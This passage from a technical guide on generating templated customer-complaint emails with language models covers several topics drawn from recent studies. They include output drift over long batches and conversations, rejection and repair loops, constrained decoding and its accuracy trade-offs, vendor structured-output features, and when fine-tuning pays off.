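So far the company has sent one request per email. It could save money by asking for a hundred emails in one reply, which would send the instruction and the four examples only once, or by keeping one chat open and asking for the next email each time. Either way, the model would write email 90 with its 89 earlier emails in its context, and email 90 may follow the prompt less closely than email 1.

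Output could drift from the prompt in several ways as a text or session gets longer. A small failure rate in each section adds up over many sections. The examples become a smaller and more distant part of the text the model reads, and the model's own output begins to act as further examples, good or bad.

### Failure rates that add up

If each section of a document meets its requirements with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ sections do so with probability

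$$P = p^n$$

If each section independently conforms to the prompt 99% of the time, a 100-section document conforms throughout about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$), and a 500-section document less than 1% of the time. For a 100-section document to have a 95% chance of conforming throughout, each section must conform about 99.95% of the time.

About one section in a hundred is faulty at any length, and section 90 is as likely to fail as section 1, so this is not drift. A company that can throw away bad emails loses very little. But a longer document is more likely to contain at least one faulty section, which matters when the whole document has to be right, as with a contract.

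For adherence to drift, the failure rate itself has to rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If a section fails with probability $\bar q$ when everything before it is correct, and each earlier failure adds $c$ to that probability, then section $t$ fails with probability

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, the hundredth section fails about 7% of the time, and the document has about three faulty sections on average, compared with one without carry-over. The chance of a flawless document is still 37%, because errors can carry over only after the first one occurs. Carry-over therefore adds errors to documents that already have one, but doesn't make faulty documents more common. The formula is conjecture, because the paper did not fit it to any data.

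Theorists disagree about how much length affects reliability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a failure rate that grows with length, assuming that a text cannot recover from an early error. That assumption fits a long argument better than a list of separate emails. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so reliability depends on a few decision points and declines more slowly than $p^n$ suggests.

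### Decline without earlier errors

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier errors explain the decline by having 23 models produce long series of template-like entries, such as the steps of a route between cities. Each entry had one correct answer that followed from the earlier ones, and most prompts included worked examples. GPT-4o's average score was 94.8 out of 100 on outputs of about 500 tokens, 83.4 at 2,000 tokens and 38.1 at 8,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 89.2 to 54.0.

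On two of the longest tasks, Ye and colleagues divided the correct output into quarters and tested models on each one, with the correct text of any earlier quarters in the prompt. The models still did worse on the later quarters, so their own earlier mistakes cannot be the only cause of the decline.

The route task also allows a check on whether errors simply compound with length, since an answer counted only if every step was right. GPT-4o got 98% of the short routes right. At a constant error rate per token, it should have got about 79% of the longest ones right, but it got 34%. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81% of the longest routes right, compared with the 70% predicted by the same calculation. The longest problems also had about ten times as much input to search, so longer output may not be the main reason for GPT-4o's drop. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

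### The model's own text as examples

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that played games, navigated mazes and used websites over many turns. As the history grew, the models' attention to their own earlier replies rose steadily, while their attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Tokens in a new reply attended especially to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, as if the model were copying their layout line by line. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia and compare it to few-shot learning from the wrong examples, in this case the model's own earlier replies.

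They then cut the history back to the latest round whenever it reached 12 rounds. The average score over eight tasks rose from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o mini. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds did not improve the average further. Cutting the history removes the model's own replies, removes old user messages and brings the instructions closer, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the gain.

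*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's earlier replies. The study kept every user message from real conversations but replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 often rated the new answers as good as or better than those written from the full history. The four models tested, including GPT-5.2, also wrote about 25% less at the median, because with the full history they tended to repeat earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for code that used one method and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code when the earlier code was left out of its context, but otherwise carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method.

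Neither paper studied a series of templated texts, where copying earlier output may help keep the layout but could also make an accidental pattern persist. If the first three emails in a chat happen to open with "I can't believe", the model now has three examples of that opening, and they are more recent than the company's own examples. The experiments on example order suggest that the latest examples often have the most influence, at least in small models.

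### Documents of up to 500 sections

He, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) ran the largest test of long templated documents. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, they asked models for stories, diaries, customer-service dialogues, Python functions and company profiles with 5 to 500 sections. In one part, randomly chosen sections had to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or cover a given theme. Most models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, met these constraints on tasks of 5 to 50 sections. On longer tasks, adherence fell and varied more from run to run. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in a 500-section task than in a 200-section one. When 100 of the 500 sections carried a constraint, no model got more than 40 of them right.

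That figure does not show whether the models stopped following the constraints or never wrote the sections. A model that wrote the first 200 sections perfectly and then stopped would also score about 40. Stopping early was common. The table shows the average output on a task that had no such constraints and asked for 100 sections and about 20,000 words.

| Model | Sections written | Words written |
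|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B (trained for long output) | 45 | 6,320 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 1,854 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 445 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 959 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 1,198 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 350 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 176 |

Some models ended with a remark, such as saying they hoped the sections were helpful. Others skipped ahead, including one that was asked for a 40-day diary but wrote a fantasy story that jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40. Another model wrote 18 normal chapters and then strings of synonyms for "admired".

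He and colleagues also tracked the attention two small Qwen models gave to the constraints in the prompt. It peaked at the start of each section, but in failed runs the peaks faded or attention spiked just before the model skipped ahead. They call this evidence correlational and list possible causes of the failures other than lost attention, such as a shortage of long texts in training.

A system built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words on the 100-section task when a program blocked early endings and raised the probability of the next section's title at the right moment. The model could evidently keep writing, and much of the shortfall came from a tendency to stop. All the models tested are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so leading models of late 2026 may keep writing for longer.

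### Instructions that must last through a conversation

In a chat, the company would state its template once and expect every later reply to follow it. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEQUOR* with simulated 50-turn conversations. They collected constraints from real chats, such as avoiding all pronouns, and dropped those that models meet by default. A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, for the average of 11 models and for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

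| Constraints | Average drop | Gemini's drop |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | about 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, others added later, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random turns | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure overstates the drift, because those conversations began with one constraint and ended with three, and three are harder to meet at any point. Adding constraints gradually still seems to hurt, because once all three applied, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

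GPT-oss-120B judged the replies. In a test on answers of known quality, it wrongly failed about 12% of the compliant ones, so true adherence was probably somewhat higher than measured throughout. Some histories exceeded a model's context length, so the program dropped their oldest turns, possibly including the constraint. This truncation cannot explain the last row, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

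When the user replaced the constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation does not in itself stop a model from following a constraint. Accuracy seems to depend on how far back the constraint is and what has come since. After each replacement, though, accuracy fell faster than it had at the beginning.

### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues tested whether a long history affects a request made at its end. They used a real session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps with the coding tool Claude Code. At chosen points, they added a question to a temporary copy of the session, so the test did not affect the original. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.

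For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they tried four output formats near the end of the session. The measure was

$$r = \frac{\text{length of the replies after the real session}}{\text{length of the replies after the filler}}$$

| Requested format | $r$ |
|---|---|
| One word, yes or no | 1.0 |
| An exact JSON string | 1.0 |
| One command, with no preamble | 13.8 |
| One sentence | 0.8 |

The exact formats did not drift, but the "no preamble" replies were about 14 times as long as after the filler. This ratio measures length at one point in one session, not how often the model broke the rule. The one-sentence replies stayed short, but their content moved toward the topic of the session, a kind of leakage.

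The JSON request asked for the fixed text `{"status":"ok"}`, so the model had nothing to choose. In a template with free slots, every Email line leaves room for a longer or chattier answer. The result therefore supports using exact labels and closed lists of values, but it does not show that templated prose will avoid drift.

Ding and colleagues tried the "no preamble" request on 12 models. The outright violations came mostly from the four Anthropic models. Several other companies' models obeyed the rule but wrote much longer replies. Newer models often stayed near a perfect score on strict formats.

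The wider study measured whether models kept their usual assistant manner, for example by declining to name a favourite programming language. The shift away from that manner appeared early and did not build up. For Sonnet 4.6, it was absent after 5 steps and clear after 25. Across 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Summarizing the history to save space, which coding tools do automatically, made almost no difference across 169 cases. The measured size of the shift depended on the judge, and the average of two judges showed none. Even so, this looks more like a quick change in style when the model starts real work than a slow decay. In *SEQUOR*, by contrast, the instruction moved further back with each turn, which may explain why adherence kept falling.

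### Does a batch grow alike?

Most of the evidence suggests that a hundred emails from a single call will resemble each other less than emails from a hundred separate calls. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write software requirements, either one or 20 per prompt. With 20 per prompt, three-word phrases recurred 25% to 28% less often across the set, and the average similarity in meaning between two items was 22% to 28% lower. Classifiers trained on the batched items scored 6 to 44 points higher on real requirements.

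Separate calls probably produce similar items because no call has access to the others' output. Each call tends toward the model's most typical answer, whereas a model writing a list can avoid what it has already written. The program already varied the domain, format, source and level of detail of the requirements, so setting variables does not by itself remove the sameness. It also spread 500 items over 72 combinations of these variables, about seven for each, so many of the calls may have produced fewer than 20 items.

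The same contrast is sharper for random numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 values from each of 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote all the values in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best model on 40%. When each value came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed the test on every distribution.

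Batches also have problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the match to the requested distribution got worse as the number of values grew. They suggest that a model can correct an early imbalance because it sees what it has written, but that in a long list small deviations accumulate faster than it corrects them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked for 1,024 values often produced the wrong number of them, and the first values were much the same from one batch to the next. Emails may behave similarly, so that 15 batches of 20 could contain 15 versions of the same opening complaint.

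These studies compare whole sets, so they do not show whether the last items in a batch resemble each other more than the first. The company can check for drift by recording each email's position in its batch. If 48 of the first 50 emails meet the requirements and 41 of the last 50 do, the gap is 14 points with a standard error of about 6, which is probably real drift. Comparing the average overlap among the first 50 with that among the last 50 would show whether variety changes too.

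### Restating, repeating, clearing and splitting

Restating the template has the best support, though most of it is indirect. The recovery in *SEQUOR* came from a new constraint, but restating an old one should help in much the same way. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores standing instructions separately from the rest of a conversation. Without the separate store, its adherence score fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The rest of the system retrieves past turns by topic, so in many cases the model probably did not see the instruction. The drop is therefore better evidence that automatically trimming a chat can harm adherence than that restating an instruction the model can still see makes a large difference.

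Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens near the end of the session. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and included one example of a request for a command with its one-line answer. It restored the "no preamble" format and shortened the replies. On four other strict formats it raised compliance by about 8 points, but an unrelated exchange with the same structure did as well. Repeating the original examples in the middle of a long job may therefore help, but this is unproven, because the benefit may come from any short, tidy exchange placed just before the request.

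Work by Wan and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues directly supports clearing the history, and doing so suits the company because each record contains everything its email needs. However, the model can then no longer see which complaints it has already written. A program can partly compensate by listing a few recent openings in the prompt as ones to avoid, though the leakage experiments suggest that naming things to avoid sometimes backfires.

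Splitting the job into short calls leaves little room for any kind of drift (see the section on enforcing the structure). On current evidence, the company should keep one email per call when exact adherence matters most, because the fixed prompt is short and repeating it a few hundred times costs little. For more variety, it can ask for batches of about ten emails, repeat the template and draw new examples for each batch, and have a program count the emails returned. No study has tested that batch size on emails, so the company should first compare it with single calls on its own model.

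## Enforcing the structure outside the prompt

Even with one email per call, some replies will have an extra line, and in others the customer will complain about the wrong thing. The company can keep rewording the prompt, or leave it alone and deal with bad output in other ways. Throwing bad emails away is the cheapest option. Sending them back for correction or blocking bad tokens while the model writes costs more, and training the model further usually costs the most.

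### Parsing and rejecting

A program checks each reply and calls the model again if the reply fails. If a share $q$ of replies fail, a second call happens with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on. One good reply therefore takes, on average,

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

calls. At $q = 3\%$, about the highest rate at which GPT-4 broke BigToM's layout, that is 1.03 calls, and 300 emails take about 309. At $q = 50\%$ it is two calls, and 300 emails take 600. For short emails, even this may cost less than another day spent on the prompt.

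The formula assumes that every record fails equally often. If half of the records fail 10% of the time and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but an email takes 5.6 calls on average and the batch about 1,670. The program should therefore stop after perhaps five attempts and set the record aside for a person to review. It should also retry the same record rather than draw a new one, which would gradually remove the difficult products from the batch.

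Rejection removes only the errors that the checker can detect. Suppose 3% of emails have an extra line and, independently, 8% mention a fault that is not in the record. A program that counts lines can reject every email with an extra line, but 8% will still mention a fault that is not in the record, or about 24 of the 300 emails.

A classifier can check content, but it also rejects some good emails. In the earlier example, 92% of the emails had the right tone, and the classifier recognized 90% of angry emails and mistook 5% of polite ones for angry. If the program keeps only emails labelled angry, the share with the wrong tone falls from 8% to about 0.5%, and the program needs an average of 1.2 calls for each email it keeps. It also discards a tenth of the angry emails. These are probably the dry or mildly annoyed ones, so the finished set would contain more shouting than real customers'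 emails do.

Reading rejected output is the best way to notice this. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data, to save every rejected sample with the reason and the name of the check that failed. They treat a sample that disappears without a reason as a bug. CuratorKIT also runs its checks for passwords, personal data and toxic text from cheapest to most expensive. The company can likewise count lines and search for "lamp" before paying for a model to judge the tone.

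### Repair and staged generation

The program can instead send the failed email back to the model with a complaint, such as "The email mentions a broken switch, which is not in the record." A repair call has to process the failed email as well as the prompt, so it is worth making only if it succeeds more often than a fresh attempt. When 97% of fresh attempts succeed, repair can do little better. Repair makes more sense for long outputs and for records that keep failing in the same way. If a model writes the complaint, a different model should do the final check, since STRIVE's gains from revision appeared much smaller when a second judge scored the results.

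A parser gives more exact feedback than a model can. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, used one to correct commands that OpenAI's Codex model wrote in small specialized languages, such as one for calendars. Codex first wrote a whole command. If the command broke the language's rules, the parser cut it back to the longest valid beginning and listed everything that could legally come next. The program picked the option to which Codex gave the highest probability, and Codex continued from there. If Codex wrote an invalid "Jean's Manager" in the middle of a command, it had to rewrite only the rest of the command from that point.

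Splitting the work across separate requests can prevent some errors, as when Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 write the means and side-effect versions of a dilemma separately. The company could use one call to write the facts of a complaint and another to turn them into an email. This doubles the number of calls, and it helps most if a program checks the facts before the second call, because any mistake in them will carry over into the email.

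### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. It works in four steps:

1. A developer writes a schema, which lists the fields of the output and the kind of value each may hold, usually in the notation JSON Schema.
2. A program turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no others.
3. Before the model picks each token, the program finds the tokens that can come next under the grammar and sets the probability of all others to zero. Programmers call this masking.
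4. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and the model picks a token as usual.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the last two steps as

$$p_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} p(s \mid s_{<t})$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens the grammar permits next, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to those tokens. A $Z_t$ near 1 means that the model was going to follow the format anyway. A small $Z_t$ means that the mask is forcing it to write something it considered unlikely.

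Suppose the company has a model add a Priority field to each email, and the schema permits only "urgent" and "not urgent". In one email, a lamp began to smoke, but the customer has already sent it back. The model would like to answer "not applicable". It begins with "not" 60% of the time and with "urgent" 30% of the time, and the other 10% goes to words the schema forbids. After "not", it gives "applicable" a probability of 95% and "urgent" 5%. If each word is one token, the chances are as follows:

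| Answer | No enforcement | Rejecting invalid answers | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 30% | 91% | 33% |
| not urgent | 3% | 9% | 67% |
| not applicable | 57% | – | – |
| anything else | 10% | – | – |

With constrained decoding, every answer is valid, but two thirds of them are the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. The mask checks only the next token, so the model can begin with "not" and then has to finish with "urgent". Rejection sampling keeps the 10:1 ratio between the valid answers but takes about three calls per answer.

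Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call token-by-token masking myopic for this reason. Several groups have developed methods that come closer to the proportions rejection gives, but sampling in exactly those proportions generally takes too much computation. More simply, the company can add "not applicable" to the permitted values and replace "not urgent" with "routine" so that no two values share a first word.

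### Valid records with wrong values

Enforcing the structure can produce valid records with wrong content. The clearest evidence comes from extraction, where a model reads a message and fills in a record. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as a reference, on 995 messages such as sick notes and IT support requests. It compared five ways of asking for a JSON record. The counts below are totals over all models.

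| Request | Perfect records | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid JSON enforced, structure not described | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example in the prompt, any valid JSON enforced | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema enforced, structure not described | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
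| Schema and example in the prompt, schema enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcing the schema on top of a good prompt almost eliminated unreadable replies but did not produce more perfect records. The number of wrong values rose by nearly half. Part of this rise comes from how errors are counted, because an unreadable reply adds no wrong values, while one made readable may add several. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 had almost no unreadable replies to begin with, and its perfect records still fell from 433 to 364. GPT-4o's faulty records rose from 473 to 555. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did improve, from at most about 200 perfect records to 390.

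Enforcing the format therefore helped a model that could not keep to it and did some harm to models that could. Tenckhoff and colleagues do not explain the harm. Enforcement may have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from working through the message before answering, but that would not explain the harm to GPT-4o. The error counts are too high, because a free-text value such as a problem description is marked wrong when its wording differs from the reference.

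Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt and enforcement method matters more than model size. The 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 each had a combined score of 0.67. But Gemma 3's score rose from 0.49 at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 12 billion, so size still matters among the smallest models.

The table also shows that enforcement does not replace the example. With the same schema enforced, describing the structure and showing an example raised the number of perfect records from 6,129 to 7,646. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that enforcement added little to a prompt that already had examples. They gave Codex 32 examples and had it translate questions about US geography into database queries. Its query matched the reference 60.7% of the time and returned the right answer 81.5% of the time. Constrained decoding raised these figures by only 0.4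 and 0.3 percentage points, so making every query valid corrected almost none of the wrong ones.

Their remedy, grammar prompting, added to each example the few grammar rules that its answer used. Codex then had to predict the rules for a new question before writing the query. The share of queries that matched the reference rose to 67.1%, and to 69.6% with constraints on both steps. The share reached 95.7% when the researchers supplied the right rules, so choosing the rules was the hard part. In their early trials, pasting the whole grammar above ordinary examples had not helped.

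Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026), in *Format Matters*, compared JSON, XML and plain key-value pairs on seven extraction benchmarks with 13 open models. Changing the format changed the F1 score by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. They recommend choosing the format for each model on a small development set. For the company, this means comparing its labelled lines with JSON on a few dozen emails before choosing between them.

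### Does a required format make models worse?

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason less accurately when answering in a JSON schema than in free text. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most later work attributed this loss to constrained decoding. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied, also in 2024, that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in other ways besides the constraint.

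Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes by testing six open models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered in free text, with a format requested in the prompt, or with the same format both requested and enforced. The results are averaged over four formats.

| Condition | Replies in valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
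| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already showed it when the format was requested but not enforced. Requested formats seem to do harm partly by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and the models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the length changed a lot in either direction.

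Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that constrained decoding does no harm at all when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The argument is short. If the correct answer $Y^*$ is itself valid, the mask never blocks it, so its probability becomes

$$p_C(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge p(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. In their tests, a model had to join the last letters of four names. They gave it the same written reasoning in both conditions and constrained only the answer, to exactly four letters. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

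The proof is correct but limited. It assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it does not cover a format enforced from the first token, which can change the reasoning too. It also compares constrained decoding with a single unconstrained attempt, not with rejecting invalid outputs and retrying. In the lamp example, "urgent" rose from 30% to 33%, consistent with the proof, while rejection would have raised it to 91%. An email has no single correct text $Y^*$, so the proof has little bearing on prose.

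The two papers also score badly formatted answers differently. Lee and colleagues counted a right answer in a broken format if a lenient search or another model could find it, while Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer they could not extract as wrong. If validity and correctness were independent in the table above, about 32% of the unenforced replies would be both valid and right, compared with 51% of the enforced ones. So constraining the output lowers accuracy a little if a person reads the replies and raises it a lot if a program has to read them.

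On current evidence, asking for a format in the prompt reduces accuracy more than enforcing it with a mask, at least in small open models. Newer closed models lose little accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were about as accurate with a requested format as without one, or more so. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the enforced format was XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the grammar but did not answer the question. It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on JSON.

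The remedy with the most support is to separate reasoning from formatting. When the open models answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Letting the models reason in a scratchpad first had a larger average benefit but lowered accuracy in 11 comparisons. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by Nguyen, Silva and others, combines reasoning and formatting in one call. The model reasons freely until it would normally stop, and then the program begins to mask tokens. This method always produced valid output and used 5 to 20 extra tokens.

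Lee and colleagues also tested writing, which is closer to the company's task. Five models wrote documents either freely or directly in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, and GPT-5.2 judged the quality. LaTeX lowered the scores by 5 to 16 points out of 100. Removing the markup before judging barely changed the result, so the prose was worse. Writing first and formatting afterwards reduced the loss to 0.5 to 7 points, while a scratchpad did not help. The company can get this benefit at no extra cost if the model writes a plain email and a program puts it into the record.

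### What the developers offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept a JSON schema with a request. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that the feature makes replies follow the schema, whereas the older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON. A reply may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request, which OpenAI reports in a separate field, or if the reply reaches the length limit and is cut off. The guide also warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and it advises telling the model what to return in that case. For other mistakes, it suggests adding examples.

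Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes failures under these features as "rarer but more catastrophic". A model that goes wrong can get stuck printing technically valid text, because the grammar permits any amount of it. Setting a maximum reply length limits the damage.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature for its current models. Anthropic compiles each schema into a grammar, which delays the first request, and keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. The grammar applies only to the final answer, so the model can still think freely beforehand. Refusals and cut-off replies may not match the schema. A value from a fixed list may also come back with different capitals, so a program should treat "Angry" and "angry" as the same. The schemas cannot limit text length or the size of a number, so a program has to check those.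 A field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, which rules out the "reason" field that researchers have often added to JSON.

Google's *Structured outputs* shows the same kind of request for Gemini, including fields limited to a few listed values. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) explains that schemas can set a minimum and maximum for numbers, and that Gemini keeps the fields in the schema's order. OpenAI also keeps that order, while Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones. The order can affect the content, because a model writes each field without seeing the later ones. If Priority comes before Email, the model has to choose a priority before it has written the email.

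### Examples, constraints or fine-tuning

For the emails as they stand, examples and a checking program are enough. The model fills only one slot, so the only format errors it can make are an extra label, line or remark, and a program can detect these and try again. A schema with one free-text field would guarantee a valid wrapper around the email, but the customer in the email could still complain about the wrong lamp.

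Constrained decoding is worthwhile when the model has to fill several slots in one reply, such as the damage, the date of purchase and the email, and another program reads them. It also suits a small model on the company's own computers that often breaks the layout. The examples should stay in the prompt, the lists of values should include a fallback such as "other", and the email should come last, after the facts it depends on.

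The company could also fine-tune a model on its own emails. OpenAI combined training with constraints when it launched Structured Outputs in 2024. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a new GPT-4o model trained on complicated schemas matched every schema in OpenAI's tests with enforcement on, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. Because the model, the training and the enforcement all changed, the comparison does not show how much the training contributed. Tenckhoff and colleagues suggest fine-tuning or checking the values as the next step against wrong content, but they tested neither. There seems to be no direct comparison of fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on templated prose.

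The saving from fine-tuning is easy to estimate. If it makes $k$ tokens of instructions and examples unnecessary, each token costs $c$, and the training costs $F$, it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{F}{k\,c}$$

emails. Suppose the examples take up 300 tokens at a price of \$1 per million, and the training costs \$30. The company would have to generate 100,000 emails to break even, and that leaves out the work of writing and checking the training emails. Fine-tuning also fixes the template in place. With examples in the prompt, the company can add a third tone in an afternoon or rotate the examples to spread out leakage, while a tuned model would need new training data. OpenAI's schemas also support fewer rules on fine-tuned models, with no patterns for text and no limits on numbers.

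Fine-tuning is not worth its cost for a few hundred emails. It might be worthwhile if the company generated emails continuously or had thousands of real ones whose style a handful of examples could not convey. The company would still need to run the same checks on the output, because a tuned model can write a valid email about the wrong problem.
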